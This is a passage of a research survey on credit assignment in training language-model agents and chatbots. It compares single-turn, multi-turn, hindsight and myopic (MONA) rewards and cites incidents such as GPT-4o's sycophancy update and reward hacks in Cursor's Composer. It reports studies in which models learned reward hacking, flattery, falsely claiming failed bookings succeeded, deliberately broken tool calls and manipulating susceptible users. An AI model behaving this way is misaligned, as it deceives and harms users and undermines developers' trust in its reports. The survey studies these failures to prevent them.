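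Much of the newer work combines the two kinds of credit. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* uses a general-purpose model to judge each step and adds that judgement to the credit for the outcome. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is closer to MONA. It breaks a teacher model's solutions into steps and rewards the student for actions similar to the teacher's, in mathematics and software tasks. The reward doesn't depend on what the student's action leads to, so the student can't earn more by using one step to set up a later one. Like on-policy distillation, this scheme needs a teacher that can already solve the problems.

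Most research on credit assignment in language models aims to pass outcome rewards back to earlier actions more accurately, not to block them. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on this problem published between January 2024 and July 2026. An agent may take more than 100 turns and receive a single reward at the end, so simple methods can penalize dozens of correct actions for one wrong tool call. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all language model training frameworks set the discount factor to 1, the opposite extreme from one-step training.

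### Agents that summarize their own work

No developer appears to have said publicly that it trains its language-model agents with MONA. At least one has described doing the opposite in a situation similar to the loan task. When agents on long tasks run out of space for their history, they write a summary and continue from it. Their later steps then depend on the summary's contents, as in the loan task.

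Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, credit these summaries with the final reward for the whole task. They chose not to reward summary quality separately, because a score designed by hand might not capture which details the agent will need. They trained the summaries because the share of software problems the same agent solved on a standard benchmark ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%, depending on which model wrote its summaries. With their full method, a 106-billion-parameter model solved 66.4%, 6.6 percentage points more than without this training. They report that the company Z.AI has used the method to train its GLM-5.2 model.

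*AutoCompact* (2026) uses a similar design, giving the decision to summarize, the summary and all later actions the same credit for the outcome. These methods don't necessarily cause hacking. If the final reward is accurate, passing it back teaches the agent to write useful summaries. But if the reward favours something the developers don't want, the summary can help the agent achieve it, as in the loan task. Higher task scores wouldn't reveal the problem.

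In *RECAP*, Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026) add a more direct reward for the summary. After the agent continues from its summary, they calculate how differently the same model would have acted with the full history. The smaller the difference, the more reward the summary receives. With a 4-billion-parameter model, this improved on the task reward alone by 4.6 percentage points on a research benchmark and 4.3 on a software benchmark.

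This reward is more specific than the final outcome but still depends on the agent's later actions, and the task reward still reaches the summary. The first reward also uses the agent's behaviour with the full history as the standard. In the loan task, a model that could see the original application might use nationality in its decision, and a summary that preserved this behaviour would have to preserve the information about nationality.

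## Experiments with single-turn and multi-turn reward from user feedback

In a chat, any credit that a reply gets for later scores passes through the user's reactions to it. Most methods for training chatbots on people's preferences block this credit by scoring one reply at a time. Researchers who want chatbots to plan ahead have been restoring it, mostly with simulated users.

### Two objectives for one conversation

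Let s be everything in the conversation up to and including the user's latest message, and let y be the chatbot's reply. A rater, or a reward model that imitates raters, gives the reply a score r(s, y). Single-turn reward trains the policy π to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big[r(s,y)\big]$$

where D is a collection of unfinished conversations. Training takes the user's messages in s as given and ignores whatever the user writes afterwards. Multi-turn reward maximizes

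$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,y_h)\right]\qquad\text{with } y_h\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_h)\ \text{ and }\ x_{h+1}\sim\text{user}(\cdot\mid s_h,y_h)$$

Here H is the number of turns and x is the user's next message, which now depends on the reply. Each reply gets credit for its own score and the scores of all later replies. Training on single-turn reward uses the same objective with a discount factor of zero between replies, but every word within a reply still gets credit for the whole reply's score.

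Many researchers give the whole conversation one score or average the scores over its turns. When conversations vary in length, summing positive scores instead would also reward the chatbot for keeping the user talking.

### Three ways to open a conversation

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to improve a cover letter. The chatbot can ask which job the letter is for, rewrite it at once in general terms, or say it is already excellent and change a few words. The chatbot replies three times in the conversation, and the user rates each reply from 0 to 10. Assume the later ratings depend only on which option the chatbot chose for its first reply. If it chose flattery, the user notices in the third turn that the letter never mentions the job.

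| Opening reply | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Single-turn credit | Multi-turn credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | 3 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 21 |
| Immediate answer | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 19 |
| Flattering answer | 8 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 16 |

The replies rank in opposite orders under the two objectives. But if the user never notices the problem and rates every reply 8, flattery earns 24 and ranks first under both. Multi-turn credit discourages flattery only when its harm reaches the user before the conversation ends. Otherwise it rewards the flattery again at every later turn.

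### What multi-turn credit adds

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) argue that a rater often can't judge a clarifying question without seeing the user's answer and what the chatbot does with it. They therefore trained on comparisons between whole conversations. In their test, a small language model plays a teacher and another plays a student who may, for example, prefer discussions to lectures. Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, wrote the example conversations and judged which of two lessons was better.

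The single-turn baseline learned from comparisons between two possible messages at the same point in a lesson. With a 3-billion-parameter teacher, Gemini Ultra preferred lessons from the standard method with multi-turn credit over the baseline's 82% of the time. A new method that learns directly from comparisons, without a reward model, won 95% of the time. With 770 million parameters, the figures were 55% and 72%. Gemini Ultra also supplied the training preferences and no students were involved, so these results show that the teachers learned to produce lessons that Gemini Ultra prefers.

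Shani and colleagues also mention a seller whose opening price is far too high. By itself, the price looks like a mistake, but it can be part of a strategy that raises the final price. Multi-turn credit can therefore train a teacher to be patient and a seller to haggle, and the objective does not distinguish tactics that help the other person from tactics that work against them.

*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan et al., 2024) separates two differences between ordinary chatbot training and multi-turn training. Ordinary training usually takes a stored conversation, treats everything before the last reply as fixed, and trains only that reply. This blocks credit between turns. It also trains the model on conversations it didn't take part in, which is the chat version of exposure bias.

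In the REFUEL method, the model writes two replies at the same point in a conversation and continues each version to the end with a simulated user. A reward model scores both conversations, and training shifts the log-odds between the two replies in proportion to the difference in scores. With a step size of 0.5, for example, a 2-point difference multiplies the odds of the better reply by about 2.7.

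The table compares four variants. Each figure is the percentage of conversations in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the model it started from, averaged over the first five turns.

| Earlier turns in training | Credit for the last reply only | Credit for later turns too |
|---|---|---|
| Partly from stored conversations | 51.5 | 54.2 |
| From the model's own conversations | 54.2 | 56.6 |

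Each change adds about 2.5 points, so much of the apparent benefit of crediting responses for later rewards comes from training on the model's own conversations, which single-turn training can also do. The gains are small, and each turn's figure comes from 500 test conversations, so chance alone could move it by about 2 points.

Gao and colleagues also ran a version in which the user's questions were fixed in advance, so the model could not influence the user. REFUEL still won more comparisons with the starting model than the single-turn method trained on its own conversations, with 79.6% against 73.4% on one dataset and 82.8% against 80.2% on another. At least some of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on steering the user, and it may come from replies that fit together better.

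### Looking a few turns ahead

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scores a reply by simulating the conversation that follows it. The model and a simulated user continue for up to w turns, and the reply's score is the average score of the resulting conversations. Each conversation's score combines task success, a penalty for long text and a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was.

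In one case, the ranking of two replies depended on w. A simulated user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply wrote the code immediately and guessed wrong several times about what the user wanted, while the other asked which tools and settings to use. A reward for immediate helpfulness favoured the code. A reward for correctness gave both replies zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. With w at 2 or 3, the question scored much higher than the code.

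Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on writing, coding and mathematics. It performed 18.5% better on average than the same model before this training, with or without a prompt that encouraged questions. In the writing task, rewards that looked ahead also gave better results than three kinds of immediate reward. In a study where 201 people wrote documents with an assistant, user satisfaction was 17.6% higher and the work took 10.4% less time with the trained model than with the untrained one. The study didn't include an assistant trained on single-turn reward, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from looking ahead.

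On a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but it answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%.

### How researchers build simulated users, and what the simulations miss

Multi-turn training needs far more conversations than developers can collect from people, so a language model usually simulates the user. The simplest approach is to give the model a goal and prompt it to act like a person. Researchers can make this more realistic by starting from a real user's first message or by adding a personality trait, such as impatience. They can also train the simulated user on messages that people wrote to chatbots.

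Simulated users tend to be too easy to work with. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 1.0% of the messages from a simulator based on GPT-4o were short, compared with 15.3% of people's messages. The simulators were also too polite, and they volunteered order numbers and email addresses that real customers leave out. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports a large gap between real users and 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compared simulators with 1,000 real conversations and found that they also miss behaviour specific to particular fields.

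Training a user simulator can also introduce reward hacking. According to *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), a simulator rewarded only for covering its task can put all the information into its first message, which no real user would do.

The strongest evidence on whether these flaws matter comes from Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant in conversations of up to five turns, changing only the simulated user between copies. Two other language models, which were given the simulated user's goal, scored each whole conversation. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the untrained one on a benchmark of real users' requests and in a study with 283 people.

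| Simulated user during training | Benchmark | People's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Real first message, then prompt | 59.9% | Not tested |
| Prompt with a personality | 61.3% | Not tested |
| Trained on real users' messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

One assistant trained with a language model prompted to play the user. Its score in conversations with that simulator rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people did not prefer it to the untrained assistant. With a simulator trained on real messages, it scored only 72.9, compared with 82.5 for the assistant that had trained with that simulator. Using a larger simulator helped only when the simulator was trained on real messages. Training with a simulated user therefore seems to help when the simulator reacts as people do. Otherwise the assistant may just learn to score well with the simulator.

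Two papers from October 2026 train assistants with simulated users. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, the simulated user's own ratings, averaged over the turns, trained a better assistant than an outside judge's ratings. *MIMESIS* freezes the simulator before training the assistant. As in MONA's loan experiment, freezing a model doesn't block the credit that passes through it. A simulator that writes realistic messages may still be easier or harder to flatter than people are.

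### Manipulation of simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns when users approve for bad reasons. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to be safe. Another language model played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the best sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst sixteenth as bad ones.

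| Setting | Turns per conversation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a harmful habit | 1 | To encourage the habit |
| Political questions | 1 | To agree with even extreme views |
| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | 2 | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on whether to try something risky | 2 | To leave out the dangers |

In the two-turn settings, the score was the average over both turns, so the first reply got credit for the second rating. In the advice setting, this meant the model gained by persuading simulated users to take the risky action, because users who took it enjoyed it and could then rate later replies more highly. Single-turn reward would remove that gain.

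Blocking gradients through later turns would not help in the first two settings, where the conversation had only one turn. A user who wants permission to gamble gives a high rating as soon as the chatbot grants it. The false claim about the booking also gets a high rating immediately, because the user can't see that the tool failed. *MONA* acknowledges that, for the same reason, its method can't solve sycophancy, in which a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 is a well-known example of sycophancy in a deployed system.

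Williams and colleagues call this feedback gaming rather than tampering, because the model mostly exploits how users already give ratings instead of changing it. Schemes that stop a model from gaining reward by changing its rater therefore address a different problem.

The researchers also tried assigning credit across conversations of up to ten steps. Training became unstable, and the models did not become significantly more harmful than with one or two turns. This is weak evidence that assigning credit over more steps is harmless, because the researchers attribute the result to their training method and think better methods would make manipulation more effective.

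### How few susceptible users are enough

Because most people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging an addiction, Williams and colleagues made only some users susceptible in a further experiment on harmful habits. A short background note described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers saw little sign that the effect would disappear if the share were smaller.

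The share of susceptible users matters little if the model can tell them apart from other users. Suppose encouragement raises a susceptible user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 3. Encouraging everyone then raises the average rating only if more than half of users are susceptible. A model that can identify susceptible users gains by encouraging only them, however rare they are, although it has fewer examples to learn from when they are rare.

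The model can learn to use an arbitrary clue. When the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, it learned to encourage users who liked red. When both groups began with identical messages, the model had to distinguish them by the rest of the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with others. In another version with only faint clues, it struggled to distinguish the groups in one turn but did so easily in two. Longer conversations therefore help a model find susceptible users, apart from any effect of assigning credit over more turns.

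Paid raters are harder to target because the model usually has no information about the person who will score its reply. It can still learn flattery that works on raters in general.

### Safety training and filtering

Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up to 75% of the data, the model learned to encourage harmful habits. But it did better on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so a developer relying on those tests could have concluded that the safety training had worked.

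The researchers also used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training, which reduced harm in several settings. In the booking setting, however, the trained model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to cast doubt on the user's plans, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination. The filter missed these replies because they looked like ordinary advice.

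The settings are artificial, since the booking tool always fails and risky actions always turn out well. The researchers reply that such behaviour can arise even if real users resemble the simulated ones only in rare cases. That is a good argument, but it doesn't show how often the behaviour would arise. They found similar results with other models of up to 27 billion parameters but did not test real users.

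### The case for hindsight

If flattery pays because its cost comes later, one remedy is to let raters see the outcome before they score the reply. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose this under the name reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A rater who scores advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences the guess. Liang and colleagues write the two ways of scoring roughly as

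$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid\text{chat})}[U]\qquad\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}[U]$$

U is the benefit the user ends up with, b is what the user believes about the world after the chat, and P is the prediction of a separate model that doesn't see the chat. Suppose a customer needs an 8K television, and the shop's chatbot falsely says that a 4K set is 8K, leaving the customer 90% sure that it is. If the right set is worth 1 and the wrong one −1, the customer's expected value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but the hindsight value is −1. The lie raises the expected value but can't raise the hindsight value.

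In the experiments, a chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer could not. A language model played the customer, chose a product and rated the chatbot, either immediately or after learning whether the product met the customer's requirement. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction while the customers' real benefit fell below zero. Training on ratings given in hindsight raised both.

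Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with the two trained chatbots. A shopper's benefit was 0 if they bought nothing and −1 if they bought an unsuitable product. If they bought a suitable one, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
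| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were almost equally satisfied with both chatbots until they learned what they had bought. The hindsight chatbot also did better on general tests of truthfulness, even though it was trained only on shopping. Liang and colleagues caution that a simple simulated outcome may not be enough for decisions with many stages.

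### MONA's objection, and an experiment that could settle it

*MONA* discusses this work and disagrees with the remedy. It describes sycophancy as single-step reward hacking and argues that feedback based on outcomes invites multi-step hacking. It cites its own loan experiment, where basing approval on a frozen model's decision brought back the hidden use of nationality. For future systems more capable than people, the paper considers it safer for overseers to judge plans in advance and for developers to address single-step hacking in other ways, such as helping overseers judge better.

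The loan result applies only partly to hindsight simulation. The model that predicts the outcome never reads the chat, so the chatbot can't mislead it the way the summaries influenced the loan decisions. But the simulated customer reads the chat before deciding what to buy, so the reward still depends on someone the chatbot can influence. This did no harm in the shopping task because the outcome measure was accurate, and the only way to get a good outcome was to help the customer find a suitable product. In the loan task, the outcome measure itself rewarded discrimination. The dispute is therefore largely about whether an overseer's forecast or the measurement of an outcome is more likely to be wrong.

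An experiment could include both kinds of error by having the chatbot first help the customer list what they need and then recommend a product. The simulated outcome would depend on whether the product matches the list. A chatbot that gets credit for the outcome could talk the customer into an undemanding list, much as the coding agent in MONA's experiments wrote tests that were easy to pass. It could also lie about a product's features, which an overseer without the product data would miss.

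Researchers could train one chatbot on immediate ratings, one on hindsight ratings and one with MONA, then measure how well the purchases met the needs that customers had before the chat. The results would support MONA's objection if the hindsight chatbot led customers to weaken their lists of needs and the MONA chatbot did not. They would support the case for hindsight if the MONA chatbot lied about features while the hindsight chatbot told the truth.

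Researchers should train the MONA chatbot twice, once with an overseer who sees only what the customer sees and once with an overseer who has the product data. Liang and colleagues compared hindsight with raters who lacked the data, and an informed rater could have caught the false claim about 8K resolution without waiting for the outcome. If informed overseers stop the lies, developers could get honest advice from single-turn reward where someone can check the facts, and would need hindsight only where nobody can.

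## Evidence from deployed chatbots and recommender systems

Companies have the users and records to test blocked credit on real people, but they rarely publish comparisons between products that differ only in how far training extends credit through the consequences of actions. The public evidence is mostly company statements, press interviews with employees, and A/B tests, in which a company randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares their behavior. This evidence can show that a harm occurred, and sometimes which release caused it, but it is much weaker for identifying which part of the training was responsible, because companies disclose only some of their training.

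### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt on April 27 and began restoring the previous version of the model on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains ChatGPT updates on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each rating applies to one reply, and OpenAI mentions no credit for what happens later in the conversation, so this looks like single-turn reward. If it was, the incident shows that real users reward flattery within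 a single reply, and limiting credit to one step does not prevent this.

OpenAI believes that the new signal and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. For example, suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.25 points above a flattering one, and three separate changes each add 0.1 points in favour of flattery. Any one change would leave the honest reply ahead by 0.15, but all three together would put the flattering reply ahead by 0.05.

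OpenAI's tests before release missed the sycophancy. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test liked the new model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users. It has since promised to add such tests, to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good, and to try some models first with volunteers.

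OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and it published no experiment that removed one change at a time. There is also reason to doubt that the thumbs ratings were the whole cause. The March version that OpenAI restored lacked the April changes, yet its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic. An older source of user feedback may have contributed. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in ziyunli's notes on *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, reported that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between two responses shown side by side, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Some employees had warned that relying too much on these choices could make the model unsafe. Users making these choices also judge one reply at a time.

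OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from April 29, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and plans to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This is close to the opposite of blocking credit, but OpenAI doesn't say how it would use long-term satisfaction, and the longer statement doesn't repeat the plan. The company could use later surveys to decide how much to trust thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, in which case training would still credit each reply only with its own score. It could also credit a reply with how satisfied the user is weeks later, which would reward the model for whatever makes people satisfied, including a growing attachment to the chatbot.

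### Choosing versions by preference and return visits

The April update also went through a selection step that measured more than single replies. Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025). OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the update with slightly different recipes and kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, according to four employees, users preferred the responses of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user, but the company released it anyway.

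Whether a person comes back tomorrow depends on the whole of today's conversation, so choosing a chatbot version by its return rate rewards long-run effects on users, even if training credits each reply only with its own score. This kind of outer loop restored hidden incentives in the unit tests by Krueger and colleagues.

The selection pressure was probably weaker at OpenAI than in those tests. Population-based training copies the winners' parameters every few steps, whereas OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it says each involved new post-training. A habit that helped one version win could still carry over through the training recipe or through the example answers, some of which existing models write. The HH episode also doesn't show that selection taught the model anything new. Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could have made every candidate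 flattering, and the return rate could then have favoured the most flattering one. To separate the effect of the ratings from the effect of selection, OpenAI would have to publish how the versions it rejected behaved.

Return visits are also an ambiguous measure. OpenAI's spokesperson told the newspaper that the company tracks whether users return because it shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is true of many visits, but users may also return because they have become dependent. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. In a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, longer daily use was associated with worse outcomes for users. The researchers stress that this is a correlation, and lonely or distressed people may use chatbots more.

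In a sample of conversations taken after it released the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, about 560,000 people. This figure isn't enough to measure how much harm ChatGPT causes, because there is no figure for similar people who don't use it. But a small share of users can be a large number of people, and Williams and colleagues found that a model could learn to treat a susceptible 2% of users differently from everyone else.

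OpenAI still had an incentive to select for return visits. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to that message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimates at about 100,000 people. Some of them said that no other model understood them as well. Asking these users about their long-term satisfaction would have favoured keeping the model.

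### A single-reply signal chosen because it predicts retention

Meta's chatbot collects a similar signal by letting users attach a heart to a reply. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which replies would get one. Only about 0.1% of replies get a heart, so they made replies with hearts 10% of the million training examples. The reward model reads up to ten turns of earlier conversation but scores only the latest reply.

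Hearts were chosen over other signals partly because they predicted whether people would keep using the product. New users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds. Retention therefore influenced the training by helping determine which single-reply signal to use, although no reply got credit for retention itself. The correlation doesn't show that earning hearts makes people stay, since people who already like a chatbot may both give more hearts and keep using it.

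The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on hearts, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on helpfulness | Weight on safety | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | Baseline |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | +28% |

The versions trained on hearts scored lower on the helpfulness and safety reward models, and helpfulness dropped more with the heaviest weight on hearts. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. When the researchers optimized harder for hearts, the model began ending replies with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!". People often leave a heart when they end a friendly conversation, so saying goodbye is an easy way to earn one. The hearts reward model also tended to score justified refusals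 lower, because people rarely send a heart after a refusal. Both problems arise within a single reply, and Meta addressed them by balancing hearts against the other two rewards.

Han and colleagues also recommend using the reward model to screen new versions before release. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. They caution that distant signals such as retention are much harder to predict from a response. Companies may therefore train on single replies mainly because distant outcomes are noisy, a reason that weakens as methods and data improve.

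### Coding assistants that retrain on their users

The code editor Cursor updates its models on users' reactions many times a day, one of the fastest training loops any developer has described. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a simplified version of the reward, in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance then earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance earns −0.15. The average is zero at a 25% chance, so the model should show nothing when the chance is lower.

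The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate. Total accepted suggestions therefore rose only about 1%, so the main gain was fewer interruptions. The real reward also accounts for suggestions that lead to others elsewhere in the code, but in the simplified version each suggestion gets credit only for its own acceptance, so the model gets no credit for training programmers to press Tab without looking. If its suggestions happened to have that effect, though, later training data would contain more acceptances, and the updates would reinforce whatever the model was then suggesting.

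*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes training Composer, Cursor's agent for longer coding tasks, on users' responses. In a cycle of about five hours, the researchers collect responses to the current version, turn them into rewards, update the model, test it and release it. In A/B tests, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

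The team reports two reward hacks. The training system originally discarded any example in which the agent called a tool incorrectly, and Composer learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail the task. If success earns 1 and failure earns −1, a real attempt at a task with a 20% chance of success averages −0.6, while a broken call carries no penalty. The team fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

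Composer also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. One-step credit usually undervalues such questions, but a quirk in this reward function overvalued them. The agent would have edited less and less if the team hadn't noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

The developers argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk when training on live use but also easier to catch, because people who are trying to get something done will complain. The two hacks only partly support this, because both made the agent visibly less useful and showed up in the developers' own data. GPT-4o's users liked the flattery in the A/B test. Complaints are a poor safeguard against hacks that please people, such as code that looks finished but fails months later, though they work well against hacks that annoy them.

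Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Its team expects agents to work for several hours between user messages, and plans to adapt training to feedback on the complete outcome. A single rating would then cover hundreds of steps, and a step could earn credit for its effect on what the user later saw. The team doesn't say how it will divide credit among the steps, and that choice would determine whether the multi-step hacks in *MONA*'s experiments become possible.

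### Recommenders trained on long-term value

Recommender companies have been more open about crediting their systems for the later effects of recommendations, because they see it as an improvement. A system trained to predict the next click tends to offer more of what a person already likes, and it gets no credit for introducing something they will enjoy for months.

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) describes a YouTube recommender trained with a policy gradient method on logs of past recommendations. The method credits each recommended video with the viewing that follows, discounted over time. According to Kevin Roose's New York Times article *The Making of a YouTube Radicalizer* (2019), Minmin Chen said in a talk that the launch raised views across the site by nearly 1%, and that the system could lead users towards a different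 state instead of recommending what was familiar. A YouTube spokesman replied that the purpose was to counteract a bias towards popular content. Both descriptions could be accurate, since the method can reward changes in users whether they broaden people's tastes or make them more predictable.

*Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) describes a Spotify podcast recommender that optimizes listening over months for hundreds of millions of people. In A/B tests, its long-term results were substantially better than those from optimizing the usual short-term measures. The Chinese video app Kuaishou trained its recommender directly on how soon people open the app again. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports lasting gains in retention and daily users.

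These reports show that crediting actions for their distant effects works at full scale, so the incentive in the simulated recommenders of Carroll and colleagues isn't just a product of simulation. They don't establish whether the real systems manipulate people, because the reported gains are in viewing, listening and return visits, which rise whether people find something they value or their tastes shift towards what is easy to supply.

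Audits of engagement ranking come closer to measuring what users want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the posts that Twitter's ranking chose for each participant with the latest posts from the accounts that person followed. The ranking favoured angry posts and posts hostile to the other political side, and readers said these made them feel worse about that side. They did not prefer the political posts it chose. Ranking by users' stated preferences reduced the hostility but may have shown people more of what they already agreed with. Twitter's ranking relied largely on predicted reactions to each post, so this is again mostly evidence about short-term reward.

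Effects on opinions have been harder to find. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and polarization did not change significantly. The experiment could not measure the effects of earlier years of algorithmic feeds, or of changing everyone's feed at once.

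### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla) describes a field experiment from November 2026 that directly tested whether a chatbot can gradually influence people. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

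Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. These shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force people into a conversation meant to persuade them.

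The larger figure fits other evidence about open persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations and found AI systems more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. The AI's advantage came from supplying more information quickly. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI limited to human writing speed and length. The AI also raised nearly three times as much money for a charity as professional canvassers did.

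In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli argues that this ability hasn't translated into real-world persuasion, because there is no sign of its use even though every campaign and intelligence agency could have it. The absence of reports is weak evidence by itself, because successful covert influence would be hard to notice. The experiment is better evidence because it compared randomly assigned groups.

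The result suggests that chatbots influence people more within a single conversation than across many. A persuasive argument works at once, so blocking credit between conversations does little to discourage it. Even single-turn reward can reinforce a persuasive reply if the person approves immediately. Open persuasion appears in a transcript that an overseer can read, but a small shift spread over eight weeks would be much harder to spot in any one reply. Blocking credit was designed for this gradual kind of influence.

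The two conditions also differed in how often the chatbot tried to persuade people. The covert chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, which may have been rare. The experiment therefore measures the effect of such a chatbot in ordinary use, but it doesn't show that a covert argument is weaker than an open one when a person reads it.

More data from this design would not show what long-horizon reward teaches a chatbot, because the experiment involved no learning. The researchers chose the goal, the topic and the method, and instructed the chatbot to argue against what people already believed. A chatbot trained on ratings or return visits would more likely agree with people, as GPT-4o did. Training would also test many approaches on many people and keep whatever worked, including approaches that work only on a few susceptible users and barely change the average effect.

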